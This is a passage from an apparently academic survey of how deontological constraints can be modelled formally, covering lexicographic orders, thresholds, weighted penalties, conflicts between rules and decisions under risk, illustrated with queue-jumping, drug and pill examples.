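The better of two options is the one with the larger number at the first position where their vectors differ. Smith argues that priority here means that a headache has no moral significance until people have taken appropriate precautions against loss of life, not that a death is infinitely worse than a headache.

The second number matters only when the first numbers are equal, so adding any multiple of the first number to the second does not change the order. For example, the vectors (−v, w) and (−v, w − 5v) rank every pair of options the same way. In this model, it is therefore meaningless to ask how much welfare a violation is worth.

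John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern raised the possibility of lexicographic utility in 1947, and Melvin Hausner worked out the theory in 1954. Peter Fishburn (1982) and Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel (1989) later took it up. Smith reports the main result, that lexicographically ordered vectors can represent preferences over both lotteries and certain outcomes if those preferences satisfy the usual axioms except continuity. Continuity is the assumption that some mix of probabilities can offset any difference in value. But Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, points out that some complete and transitive orders have no such representation, even if the vectors can have infinitely many entries.

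### When a single number is enough

One might still hope that a cleverly chosen number could do the work of the vector. If violations are whole numbers, it can. Zheng, in *A Note on Utility Representations of Lexicographic Preferences*, gives a formula for orders whose first criterion is a whole number. Applied to the queue, it becomes

u(x) = −v(x) + arctan(w(x))/π.

The arctangent of welfare is always strictly between −π/2 and π/2, so the second term is always strictly between −1/2 and 1/2. A difference in welfare can therefore never add as much as the 1 that a violation subtracts. The options rank in the same order as before, with waiting at 0, the slower line at −0.468, jumping one queue at −0.505 and jumping both at −1.503.

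Smith mentions a similar device for headaches. One headache counts as −1, two as −1½, three as −1¾ and so on. The total never reaches −2, so a death can be given that value and rank as worse than any number of headaches. This is harmless as a way of recording an order, but hard to defend as a measure of how much people matter, because the second sufferer counts for half as much as the first.

The trick fails if the first criterion is continuous, as when the model scores severity by the exact time that others lose. No real-valued utility function represents a lexicographic order over two continuous quantities, a result for which Gérard Debreu's 1954 work is usually cited. Dean gives a short proof in the lecture slides *Utility Maximization 2*.

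Assume that such a function u exists. For each level of severity s, consider one option with welfare 1 and another with welfare 2. The second is better, so u(s, 2) > u(s, 1), and these two utilities form the ends of an interval. At any lower severity t, even the option with welfare 1 is better than both options at severity s. So u(t, 1) > u(s, 2), and the interval for t lies entirely above the interval for s. No two intervals therefore overlap. Each contains a rational number (a fraction of two whole numbers), so we can assign a different rational number to each level of severity. Since all the rational numbers can be listed in a sequence, the levels of severity could be too. But the levels of a continuous quantity cannot be listed in this way, so u cannot exist.

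Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020) prove in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences* that a utility function exists if and only if the levels of every criterion before the last can be listed in a sequence. Rounding severity to the nearest minute would therefore make a utility function possible again. It would also restore some ties, which welfare could then decide. But it would create a jump at every rounding boundary. Options that take 19.4 and 19.6 minutes from other people would round to 19 and 20, and no amount of welfare could make up for the twelve-second difference.

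People sometimes choose lexicographically. Shi and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which about two-thirds of participants used lexicographic rules to evaluate smartphones. That is weak evidence about moral choices such as whether to jump a queue to avoid missing a flight, where many people would take the outcome into account if it were serious enough.

### Rules that hold up to a point

A threshold constraint allows for this. It lets the traveller catch her flight and stops her from jumping a queue for a gain of 60. But it runs into trouble on the ordinary day if she can wait, jump one queue or jump both. Writing each option as a pair, with violations first and welfare second, the comparisons are

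(0, 0) beats (1, 60), because the gap of 60 is below the threshold

(1, 60) beats (2, 120), because that gap is also 60

(2, 120) beats (0, 0), because the gap is 120.

The ranking is cyclic, so none of the three options is permissible, and a dealer could use the money pump on anyone with these preferences.

The psychologist Amos Tversky studied preferences of this form in 1969 and called them lexicographic semiorders. The chooser takes the option that is better on a first criterion if the difference is big enough, and otherwise compares the options on a second criterion. Tversky offered people gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5 to $4. Some of them chose the bigger prize when the chances were close and the better chance when the chances were far apart, so their preferences formed cycles.

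In Tversky's terms, welfare is the first criterion of the threshold constraint and the rule is the second, because the rule determines the choice only when the difference in welfare is too small to do so. This order may be surprising when the threshold is high, since the rule then seems to come before everything else.

The cycle might be welcome in a descriptive model, if people's moral judgements really are cyclic, but a model that has to issue instructions must avoid it. It could do this by comparing each violating option only with the best option that breaks no rule. Jumping both queues then gains 120, which is over the threshold, while jumping one gains 60, which is not, so the traveller may push in twice but not once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a grimmer version of the same fault. If one may kill an innocent person to save some number of people, and the number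 in danger is one short, it may be permissible to pull one more person into danger so that the killing saves enough people.

Another method sorts welfare into bands, such as 0 to 99 and 100 to 199, and ranks options in a higher band above those in a lower one. This puts jumping both queues first, waiting second and jumping one third. The ranking has no cycle, because an option's band doesn't depend on the other options. But a gain from 99 to 100 now overrides the rule, while a gain from 0 to 99 doesn't.

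The remaining repair is to require more than 100 extra units of welfare for each additional violation. Jumping both queues must then beat waiting by more than 200 units. It doesn't, so waiting beats both of the other options. An option with k more violations wins exactly when its extra welfare is more than 100k, that is, when it has the higher value of w − 100v. The threshold therefore acts as a weight of 100 on each violation, except that exact ties still go to the option with fewer violations.

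If a transitive ranking uses a threshold on the welfare gap, and the threshold's size depends only on the violations, then each violation adds a definite amount to a total penalty, though the second may add less than the first. Let T(i, j) be the gain that an option with j violations has to exceed in order to beat an option with i. If T(0, 2) is less than T(0, 1) + T(1, 2), one can choose two gains, each just too small to justify one more violation, that together exceed T(0, 2), which produces the cycle above. If T(0, 2) is greater than the sum, one can build a cycle in the opposite direction. The two sides must therefore be equal, and the same argument applies to any other numbers of violations.

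Philosophers distinguish a fixed threshold from a sliding scale, on which the threshold rises with the wrongness of the act. For example, stepping on a snail takes much less to justify than stepping on a baby. The encyclopedia entry mentions a 1982 argument by Amartya Sen that may show that the sliding scale always gives the same verdicts as a consequentialism that puts extra weight on what the agent does. Requiring 100 units per violation is a small example of this equivalence.

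It is also unclear whether a rule still carries weight beyond the threshold. Suppose that on the day of the flight the traveller could gain 480 by jumping one queue or 490 by jumping both. If the rule lapses and only consequences matter, she should jump both to gain the extra 10. If each violation still counts as a loss of 100, she should jump only one. Threshold deontologists, who accept constraints of this kind, disagree about which is right.

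### Paying for a violation

A finite penalty for breaking a rule is simple, gives a transitive ranking and allows the rule to be broken in an emergency. Computer scientists use the same idea when they assign a penalty to each broken constraint and minimize the total. In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, Zamir and Medina want to add moral constraints to economic models so that economists can respect those constraints without giving up their methods. They propose threshold functions to determine when infringing a constraint is permissible.

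The objection to giving a rule a weight is that breaking it becomes one more loss to set against the gains. If each violation counts as a loss of 100 units, the traveller may jump the queue for a net gain of 101 but must wait if the gain is 99, as if she were deciding whether to take a toll road. The gain can also come from something trivial. Suppose a film star could walk to the front, to the mild delight of 500 people in the departure hall. If each of them gains 1 unit and the queue loses 20, the net gain is 480, as much as the traveller gains by catching her flight, so any weight that allows her to jump the queue also allows him to.

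A modeller could try to exclude some gains before adding up the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses Joseph Raz's idea of a protected reason, on which a norm gives a reason to comply and also removes the force of certain opposing reasons. The rule about queues might exclude entertainment and business profits but not missed flights. The modeller would then have to specify which gains the rule excludes, and the weight on the rule would no longer determine the result by itself.

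Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, asks whether Zamir and Medina's functions are the right way to think about limits on rules. He points to the sudden jumps in people's moral judgements and to what it is like to follow a rule. A function can include a jump, so the jumps are less of a problem for the mathematics than for the explanation. Someone who refuses to push into a queue because it isn't her turn has not usually calculated that the gain is less than 100.

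### The dispute over where the threshold lies

In a 1989 article on torture, the legal philosopher Michael Moore declared himself a threshold deontologist, meaning that he thinks moral constraints give way when enough is at stake, even the constraints against killing or torturing an innocent person. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) reports that Moore would override a constraint especially to avert something horrible, rather than merely to make people quite well off. A single welfare score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of benefit.

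Larry Alexander argues that thresholds are arbitrary and ad hoc. If a thousand lives are enough to justify torture, it is hard to see why nine hundred are not. He also thinks that deontologists add thresholds to escape devastating counterexamples and that nothing else in their theory supports them.

In *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, Ellis (1992) set out the problem as four claims that cannot all be true. He imagines a series of cases in which terrorists will kill their hostages unless you murder someone. The first case has one hostage, the second has two, and so on up to 400.

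1. At some number of hostages, the murder stops being wrong.
2. There is no non-arbitrary way to specify the number.
3. That number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

Some philosophers reject the second claim and say that a wise person can judge where the line falls. Ellis calls this "little more than bluff and rhetoric" unless there are considerations to base the judgement on. The fact that ten deaths are much worse than two is not a reason to draw the line at ten.

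A more popular response is to reject the first claim. No particular number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, and perhaps no particular number of hostages separates wrong murders from permissible ones. Ellis allows that the change may be gradual, but one still has to explain why it happens between 50 and 60 hostages and not between 7 and 20. Agreement among speakers settles roughly where red turns into orange. Ellis denies that agreement could settle a moral question, because a person must be able to ask whether her whole group is wrong.

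This is a strong objection to defending threshold deontology by appeal to vagueness, but a descriptive model only has to estimate where people draw the line, however bad their reasons are.

Ellis suggests taking the law as a guide. Speed limits exist to reduce danger, so we can tell roughly when a driver taking a heart attack patient to hospital may exceed one. Legislators can choose a range for good reasons and then pick an arbitrary point within it. Ellis thinks moral requirements could work the same way if they had the same sources and aims as legal ones. This would mean giving up the idea that some acts are wrong by their nature, which is why many people became deontologists. Engineers may find the proposal easier to accept because they have to choose a specific number for a program anyway.

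*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore's reply to Alexander, argues that we should first ask how a duty takes priority over good consequences in everyday cases. If it does so because it is the more stringent obligation, it is not ad hoc for it to yield to a still more stringent obligation to prevent a disaster, since the same principle applies on both sides of the threshold.

This answers the complaint that thresholds are foreign to the theory, provided someone can explain stringency without inferring it from the verdicts, as the chapter requires. If duties and benefits can be placed on one scale of stringency, the threshold is the point at which they balance, and its location is no more mysterious than any other comparison between unlike values. But if degrees of stringency add up in the usual way, the theory gives violations weights that can be traded off against benefits,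 and Moore has to say how it differs from a consequentialism with unusual weights.

Löschke (2025), in *Agent-Relative Deontological Thresholds*, prefers not to weigh constraints against consequences. A constraint holds regardless of consequences unless a moral catastrophe threatens, and what counts as a catastrophe can differ from one person to another. In the main example, from the film *Death in Brunswick*, Carl has killed a man more or less by accident, and his friend Dave helps him hide the body. Löschke thinks Dave may be morally required to help, although it would be wrong for a stranger to do so. If friendship and family ties simply made reasons weightier, a politician might also be required to find government jobs for his unqualified children.

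A model could represent this view by giving each agent a separate threshold, much as ≽ᵢ gives each agent a separate ranking. Löschke does not specify where to set these thresholds. "Moral catastrophe" is here a technical term for any outcome bad enough to justify breaking the constraint in question, so even a slightly bad outcome might count as one when the constraint is to keep a very minor promise.

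Floris and Timmer discuss a parallel problem in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025). Many philosophers hold that a being has moral status if it has some property, such as a mental capacity, to a sufficient degree. Critics ask why a being with very slightly less of that property should have no moral status. Floris and Timmer also reject the answer that the threshold is merely vague, and they argue that crossing it brings a moderate change in status, not a radical one. Something similar might help with rules, since an arbitrary line matters less if less depends on which side of it an act falls. But a rightness function has only two verdicts, permissible and wrong, so a model would need degrees of wrongness to make the change between them more moderate. Ellis thinks deontologists can accept such degrees, because murder and theft may be equally prohibited without being equally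 serious.

### Rules that conflict with each other

So far there has been only one rule. Suppose again that the traveller has promised her sister to be on the flight, which is about to close. Waiting breaks the promise, and going to the front breaks the queue rule. The filter deletes both options. A lexicographic order can decide between them, but first someone has to rank the rules. If promises come first, the vectors list broken promises, jumped queues and welfare in that order:

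front: (0, −1, 480)

wait: (−1, 0, 0).

She should go to the front. If the rule about queues ranks first, the first two numbers change places and she should wait. If the two rules have equal rank and the model adds their violations together, each option has one violation, and she should go to the front because that option has higher welfare.

Ranking rules by kind gives the most trivial violation of a higher rule priority over the gravest violation of a lower one. If keeping promises ranks above respecting queues, a traveller who has promised to send her sister a photograph from the departure lounge by noon may push past any number of people to do so. If the ranking is reversed, she may not step ahead of one person even to keep a promise on which her sister's life depends. Giving each violation its own weight, according to its seriousness, avoids both results, but it turns every rule into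 a quantity that can be traded off against others.

Lawyers face this choice when constitutional rights conflict with each other or with public interests. Spector, in *Constitutional Proportionality and Moral Deontology*, distinguishes four structures for settling such conflicts: balance and threshold, which are scalar, and derogation and hierarchy, which are not. Courts that ask whether a limit on a right is proportionate rely on the scalar structures, and critics accuse them of ignoring rights and maximizing the interests of society. Spector answers that proportionality still attaches great importance to rights. A model that gives a rule a large weight does the same, but this will not satisfy anyone who thinks that certain rights should never be traded off.

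Another approach is to write the rules so that they never conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls supporters of this approach specificationists. They hold that "do not murder innocents" is short for a much longer norm that includes exceptions and priority rules. "Do not jump the queue" might similarly end with "unless waiting would break a serious promise". If every norm were complete, a filter would always leave at least one option. Many philosophers find this ad hoc, because the exceptions seem to be added to fit verdicts already reached. Defenders reply that we already have to distinguish wrongs very finely to punish fairly, and that such norms have less need of a lawgiver to issue a general moral code.

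W. D. Ross, writing in the 1930s, kept the rules short and reduced their force. A promise creates a prima facie duty, which becomes a duty all things considered only if nothing overrides it. The traveller then has two prima facie duties but only one real obligation. If good outcomes can override a duty, the theory risks collapsing into consequentialism, according to the encyclopedia entry. If only other duties can, the theory needs an account of which duty gives way to which, and when. That account would contain the same exceptions and priority rules as the specificationist's long norms.

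## Priority when a violation is only possible

The procedures in the last section all begin by counting violations, so they assume that the agent knows whether she is about to break the rule. The traveller who thinks there is a one in ten chance that a short line is the head of the main queue does not know whether joining it would break the rule. A penalty of 100 per violation would become an expected penalty of 10, but it is unclear what a rule with strict priority over welfare requires of someone who will probably not break it.

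The word "permissible" is also ambiguous when people act on incomplete information. Lazar gives the example of Australian firefighters who burn off vegetation to reduce the danger of bushfires. Suppose they light a fire in the morning, and in the afternoon the wind changes and blows towards the town. Lighting the fire was objectively wrong, but it may have been subjectively permissible, meaning permissible given what the firefighters knew that morning. Theories of risk are about subjective permissibility, so R(S) will now stand for the options that are permissible given the agent's evidence.

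Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, traces the problem to Robert Nozick's 1974 work on natural rights. Shelly Kagan argued in 1991 that a constraint must apply to every risk of a violation, to none, or to some set of risks with an arbitrary boundary. The first two options are untenable. A rule against every risk would forbid almost everything, since driving a car may injure someone and buying a shirt may support a cruel employer. Because even a gunman might miss, a rule that applied only to violations sure to happen would forbid almost nothing. Critics have also accused consequentialism of having no plausible way to deal with uncertainty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*.

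### An infinite penalty

Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, argue that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of rule-based theories. Other versions fit less easily, so they conclude that decision theory is not necessarily ethically neutral. Absolute prohibitions are a hard case because, if every headache adds the same amount of harm, enough headaches will outweigh any finite penalty for killing. The penalty has to be infinite to forbid killing no matter how many headaches it would prevent.

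Smith shows what goes wrong with an example about a doctor. Her patient will die without treatment, and she can choose from three drugs. Each will cure the disease but may trigger a fatal reaction, with a probability of 0.2 for the first drug, 0.01 for the second and 0.00000001 for the third. She should obviously give the third. But if a death has a utility of minus infinity, then

0.2 × (−∞) = 0.01 × (−∞) = 0.00000001 × (−∞) = −∞.

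The three drugs and giving no drug at all come out equally bad. Expected utility theory permits any option with the highest score, so the doctor may choose any of the four, including letting the patient die. Lee-Stronach calls this the permissiveness problem.

An infinite penalty also creates what he calls the problem of risk. Suppose your friend has a headache and you could drive to the pharmacy for painkillers, with perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone on the way. An infinite penalty multiplied by that chance is still infinite, so driving is as bad as killing someone for certain. You would therefore have to stay at home, even if a million friends had headaches.

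### Separate expectations for lives and headaches

The vectors from the last section solve the first problem. Lexicographic expected utility theory gives each outcome such a vector and takes the expected value of each position separately:

EUᵢ(A) = the sum, over all outcomes O, of Pr(O | A) × uᵢ(O).

Here Pr(O | A) is the probability of outcome O if the agent performs act A, and uᵢ(O) is the number in position i. The agent then compares the resulting vectors as before. If a death is (−1, 0) and a headache is (0, −1), the doctor's options are

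no drug: (−1, 0)

first drug: (−0.2, 0)

second drug: (−0.01, 0)

third drug: (−0.00000001, 0).

She must give the third drug, as she should.

This ordering violates the continuity axiom. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. Continuity requires some probability p at which B is exactly as good as a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. In the example of the three holidays, the axiom guaranteed that some chance of Cardiff would make the lottery as good as Bangkok. Now let A be no headache, B a headache and C a death. The lottery is worth (−(1 − p), 0) and the headache is worth (0, −1). The lottery is worse than the headache for every p below 1 and better when p equals 1, so no value of p makes them equally good.

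Many people would be happy to give up continuity in cases like this. They say they would not accept any risk of death, however small, for $10. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson reply that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though a car might hit them.

Lexicographic expected utility theory forbids driving to the pharmacy, even though the drive is much like crossing the street. Driving is worth (−0.0000001, 0) and letting your friend suffer is worth (0, −1), so driving ranks lower because its first value is lower. The theory also forbids the traveller at the airport from joining the short line. If joining it would let her catch her flight, its expected vector is (−0.1, 480), which ranks below (0, 0) for waiting.

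Risk also makes ties in the first position rarer, because an expected number of violations can take any value. Even in the main line there is a tiny chance that the traveller has walked past someone waiting, and this chance is almost never exactly the same for two lines. She would therefore have to choose the line with the lower chance, even if the difference were only in the seventh decimal place and the choice made her miss her flight.

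### A threshold for the probability of a violation

A natural repair is to forbid an act only if it is likely enough to break the rule. Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing*, finds it very implausible that one should refuse to save many lives solely because of a 1% chance of violating a constraint. But he is puzzled that a small risk should be tolerable when a knowing violation is so awful. He guesses that certain prohibited acts set a person's will against a basic good, such as the life of an innocent, and that this happens when the person is very likely to kill but not when the risk is small.

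If Pruss is right, the wrongness of an act need not shrink in proportion to the probability of a violation. It remains unclear how likely a violation must be before the agent's will is against the good.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a different objection in 2006, which is that a threshold can permit several acts one at a time and forbid them together. Suppose the threshold is 15%. The traveller has to change planes, and at each of two airports she sees a short line with a 10% chance of being the head of the main queue. Each risk is below the threshold, so she may join both lines. But if the two risks are independent, the probability that she jumps at least one queue is

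1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19,

which is above the threshold. Described as a single plan, the same behaviour is wrong. Lee-Stronach calls this the agglomeration problem. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because it only takes more airports to reach it.

### What Lee-Stronach proves

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach asks whether any absolutist theory can handle risk. He builds on Dietrich and List's framework, in which a theory's verdicts depend on the morally relevant properties of each option, and sets five conditions.

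- Action Guidance: every act that has a moral property is either permissible or impermissible.
- Impermissible Risk: some acts are absolutely impermissible although they are not certain to violate a constraint.
- Permissible Risk: some acts are permissible although they might violate one.
- Moral Equivalence: morally equivalent acts in morally equivalent situations have the same status.
- Moral Dominance: if two acts do equally much good but one is less wrongful, then only that one is permissible when the agent must choose between them.

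In some theories, the evaluation of an act depends only on its own prospect (its possible outcomes and their probabilities), not on the alternatives. Lee-Stronach calls this option absolutism and proves that no such theory can meet all of the first four conditions. The proof generalizes the story about the two airports.

Impermissible Risk and Permissible Risk imply that some prospects are too risky and others are not, so there must be a boundary between them. The boundary could be a probability of violation, as in the airport example, but the argument also works for other measures of risk. Suppose each act in a series falls on the permissible side. One can also describe the whole series as a single act. This is the same behaviour under another description, so by Moral Equivalence the single act is permissible too. But if the series is long enough, its combined prospect will fall on the impermissible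 side. The single act is then both permissible and impermissible, contrary to Action Guidance.

The appendix to the paper shows that the proof also needs Moral Separability, the assumption that a property adds the same moral value to an act whatever other properties the act has. An option absolutist could therefore avoid the proof's conclusion by claiming that a series of risks has moral properties that none of the individual risks has. The absolutist could also claim that one level of description is the right one, so that the traveller's choice at each airport counts as an act and her itinerary doesn't. Lee-Stronach doubts that anyone can do this without seeming ad hoc.

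A second result replaces Moral Equivalence with Moral Dominance, and again no option absolutist theory can meet all four conditions. Suppose a traveller has to take one of two ways into the departure hall. The first has a 60% probability of involving queue-jumping and the second 90%, but they are otherwise equal. With a threshold of 15%, both are wrong. But Moral Dominance requires the first to be permissible, since it is the less wrongful of the two.

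This second result is harder to reject, because it doesn't depend on how one divides behaviour into acts. It is also a strong reason to let a verdict depend on the alternatives, but doing so is not enough to preserve a constraint. If a theory maximizes expected moral value and accepts Moral Separability, each additional good adds to an act's value, and enough of them will outweigh any finite wrong.

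Lee-Stronach finds two ways to meet all five conditions and still keep the constraint. Both belong to what he calls property absolutism, on which certain wrong-making properties make an act impermissible whatever else is true of it. The first ranks acts by expected rightness first and expected goodness second, which is lexicographic expected utility again. The second limits how much value good consequences can have when they compete with doing what is right.

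To justify these rules, Lee-Stronach rejects Moral Separability. The value of the good you do may depend on whether you did certain kinds of wrong to achieve it. If you have a child tortured to make everyone else happy, their happiness counts little or not at all in favour of your act. He finds a similar thought in Kant, who held that a good will is the condition of every other good, even happiness.

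This is a reasonable defence of strict priority when the wrong is certain. It is less convincing when the wrong is merely possible, since a driver who reaches the pharmacy safely has not tortured or killed anybody. The lexicographic rule easily satisfies Permissible Risk, because that condition requires only that some risky acts be permissible. Every option the doctor has might kill the patient, so permitting the third drug is enough, but the rule still forbids the drive to the pharmacy. Lee-Stronach accepts that under this rule the slightest prospect of doing right takes priority over any prospect of doing good.

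### Leaving small risks out

*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) proposes that a lexicographic model should omit outcomes whose probability is low enough. A risk that one may leave out of a decision is called de minimis. Martin Smith (2025) keeps these outcomes in the model and changes the decision rule instead. The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose a threshold, say 1 in 5 million.
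2. List the possible outcomes of each act and strike out those whose probability is below the threshold.
3. Scale up the probabilities of the remaining outcomes so that they add up to 1.
4. Work out the expected utility for each position in the vector and compare the acts lexicographically.

For the drive to the pharmacy, the fatal accident has a probability of 1 in 10 million, which is below the threshold, so the second step removes it. A safe arrival then has a probability of 1, and the drive is worth (0, 0). This is better than (0, −1), the value of letting your friend suffer, so you may go. If somebody would certainly die, the second step would not remove the death, and no number of headaches would justify the drive.

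In Smith's version, ignoring a de minimis risk is optional. Staying at home still ranks first in the ordinary lexicographic calculation, and he leaves open whether that makes it permissible too.

The model should keep the improbable outcomes because new evidence can make them more probable. Suppose an act has three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and the threshold is 0.001. The third outcome is negligible. If the agent then learns that the first will not happen, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.99 and 0.01, which puts the third well above the threshold. A model that had omitted the third outcome could not make this update.

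People often defend neglecting small risks as a way to save time, but Smith thinks that even an agent with unlimited time might need to neglect them. If she treats every drive as a matter of life and death, her friend's headache will never affect whether she drives.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring improbable outcomes has serious drawbacks for rational choice. One is that the agent can no longer distinguish between the risks she ignores. Suppose there are two roads to the pharmacy, and the chance of killing someone is 1 in 10 million on the first and 1 in 6 million on the second, both below the threshold. If the second road is slightly more pleasant, Smith's calculation ranks it higher, although it is considerably more dangerous.

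### The pile of pills

Barrington also objects that the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Smith's own example shows how serious this is. Your friend has a headache, and you have 10 million pills that look the same. One is poisoned and the rest are painkillers. If you hand over a pill at random, the chance of killing your friend is 1 in 10 million, the same as for the drive, so with the same threshold you may do it.

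Now suppose ten of the pills are poisoned. The total chance of a death is 1 in a million, which is above the threshold. But each poisoned pill has only a 1 in 10 million chance of being the one you pick. The verdict therefore depends on whether death counts as a single outcome or death from each pill counts as a separate one.

| How one lists the outcomes | What falls below the threshold | Handing over a pill |
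|---|---|---|
| One for poison, one for painkillers | nothing | impermissible |
| One for each poisoned pill, one for painkillers | all ten poisonings | permissible |
| One for each pill in the pile | everything | no verdict |

In the last row, the second step of the calculation strikes out all 10 million outcomes. The third step then has nothing to scale up, so the expected utility is undefined. Smith calls this the threat of collapse. The threat extends beyond pills, because one can divide almost any outcome further, for example by exactly when it happens.

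A modeller could group outcomes that are equally bad. The ten poisonings would then count as one outcome, and handing over a pill would be impermissible. But suppose the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two people, and so on up to ten. These outcomes are not equally bad, so they would count separately, and each would fall below the threshold. Handing over a pill would then be permissible in this case, where more lives are at stake, but not in the original one.

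Lee-Stronach proposes comparing each outcome with the most probable outcome of the same act and ignoring it only if it is much less probable. The most probable outcome is never ignored, so the calculation always has at least one outcome to consider. But the verdict can still depend on how the outcomes are described. Smith shows that if outcomes can be divided without limit, one can pick any possible outcome and divide all the others so finely that each becomes negligible in comparison. Depending on the description, you would consider only the poisoning or only the relief of the headache.

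### Measuring risk by abnormality

Smith traces the trouble to the fact that a large risk can be divided into many small ones. Suppose someone spends an hour unprotected in a quarantine building, with a 0.8 probability of catching a contagious disease. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the average probability of catching it in any one second is only about 0.0002. If the person ignores the risk in the first second because it is so small, they should ignore it in every other second too, and they will have ignored a total risk of 0.8.

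He suggests judging whether a risk is de minimis by how abnormal the outcome would be, which he calls normic risk. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need explaining. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car killed someone on a short trip, we would want to know how it happened. Perhaps the brakes failed, or someone ran into the road. Catching a disease in the quarantine building would need no such explanation, whether it happened in the first second or the last.

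The model gives each outcome a degree of abnormality, starting at 0 for the most normal. For two outcomes X and Y that cannot both happen,

probability of (X or Y) = probability of X + probability of Y

abnormality of (X or Y) = the lower of the two abnormalities.

An outcome can therefore have a high probability even if each of its parts has a tiny one. But if an outcome is normal, at least one of its parts must be just as normal. Since it is perfectly normal for an act to have some outcome or other, at least one of its possible outcomes has degree 0, however finely one divides them, so the threshold can never remove them all.

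Abnormality determines which outcomes the agent may ignore, and the model then calculates expected utilities from the probabilities of the rest. Dividing an outcome into more specific ones can still change a verdict if the outcome covers possibilities that are not equally normal. "Arriving late", for example, covers being late because of traffic and being late because the brakes failed. Smith proves that once each outcome contains only equally normal possibilities, dividing the outcomes further doesn't change the verdicts.

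In the pill case, picking one pill requires no more explanation than picking any other, so every outcome has degree 0. With ten poisoned pills, handing one over is worth (−0.000001, 0), which ranks below (0, −1), so it is forbidden. The same is true with one poisoned pill in a pile of a billion. Yet driving to the pharmacy is permitted, even though it is a hundred times more likely to kill someone.

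Smith uses the difference to answer Steele and Stefánsson. A person who crosses a street for $10 can still refuse a lottery that offers $10 at the same risk of death, because being run over would be abnormal and losing a lottery would not. Many people do feel this way about such cases, but whether they should is a separate question. The friend with the headache might well prefer the pill from the pile of a billion to a trip that is more likely to kill someone.

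In the airport case, the proposal gives more weight to the traveller's evidence about the line than to the probability of a violation. If a sign marks the short line as a lane for late passengers, a violation would need some explanation, such as the sign being left over from yesterday, and she may be entitled to ignore the possibility. If there is no sign and she is guessing, a violation would not be unusual, so she must wait, even if she thinks its probability is one in a thousand and she will miss her flight.

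Smith worries more about the opposite mismatch, where an outcome is abnormal but still quite probable, because the model may then allow the agent to ignore it. He suggests a more demanding threshold when the stakes are high, but he calls the possibility troubling and leaves it for later work. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) uses the same distinction to clarify what it means to have a right that others not expose us to a risk of harm.

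### Capping the value of small benefits

Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2023), in *Absolutism and its Limits*, call it untenable to treat a life as infinitely more important than minor ailments, because no benefit could then outweigh any risk to a life. They say that putting a bound on the total value of the minor benefits seems more promising. Any number of headaches then counts for less than one death, but a headache can still outweigh a small enough chance of death. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that orthodox expected utility theory can answer the critics of absolutism. D. Black also explores finite bounds in a 2020 article on absolute prohibitions under risk.

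The arctangent formula from the last section is already a bounded utility function. If we divide welfare by 1,000 before applying it, it becomes

u(x) = −v(x) + arctan(w(x)/1000)/π.

When the traveller knows whether she is breaking the rule, this still ranks every option by violations first and welfare second. But if the violation has a probability of 0.1, its expected penalty is only 0.1. A gain of 480 from catching the flight is worth about 0.142, so she may join the short line. A gain of 60 is worth only about 0.019, so she must wait. Because the arctangent term never reaches 0.5, no gain would justify a violation with a probability of 0.5 or more.

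These verdicts are sensible, and the formula needs neither a vector nor a list of outcomes to ignore. But they depend heavily on the division by 1,000. Without it, a gain of a single unit would be worth 0.25 and would justify the same risk. Both versions rank the options identically when there is no uncertainty, so a rule for such cases does not determine which version to use under uncertainty.

The usual arguments for maximizing expected utility are also hard to reconcile with moral constraints. One is that people who maximize it will get more of what they want in the long run. Lazar rejects this as a justification for deontologists, who deny that good long-run results always justify the means. Another argument, which he attributes to Graham Oddie and Peter Milne, assumes that an extra 0.01 of probability matters equally whether it raises a risk from 0.1 to 0.11 or from 0.9 to 0.91. Anyone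 who believes in a threshold will deny that. Lazar still thinks that deontologists need a decision theory, partly because engineers are already building artificial agents on the standard one. He warns that without an alternative, future AI agents "will all be consequentialists".

It also matters which benefits count towards the bound. Take Smith's scale from the last section, on which a death counts as 2 and successive headaches as 1, ½, ¼ and so on. Suppose 24 people in another country have headaches that nobody can treat. If their headaches count, the total is already so close to 2 that any number of further headaches could add only about 0.00000012. The drive to the pharmacy has an expected cost of 2 × 0.0000001 = 0.0000002. So you may not make the drive, even if you could cure a million people. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory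 timid if it lets someone pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. More than 24 people always have headaches somewhere, so a theory that counts them all would always be timid.

It seems better to count only the headaches that a particular choice affects. Relieving your friend's headache is then worth 1, and the drive is easily permissible. But suppose ten million people each make such a drive for a friend. On average one person will die, which is a loss of 2, and curing all the headaches is worth slightly less than 2. If we evaluate the ten million drives as one plan, the plan is wrong although every drive in it is permissible. This is the agglomeration problem again. An absolutist may be glad to condemn the plan, since it sacrifices a life to cure headaches, but then has to explain what is wrong with it if none of the drivers does anything wrong.

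## Exceptions as defeated or inapplicable rules

Weights and thresholds can represent an exception to a rule only as a case where a larger consideration outweighs the rule. Many exceptions don't involve outweighing. Sometimes a person does what a rule forbids for an ordinary reason and nobody minds, because the rule doesn't apply to her.

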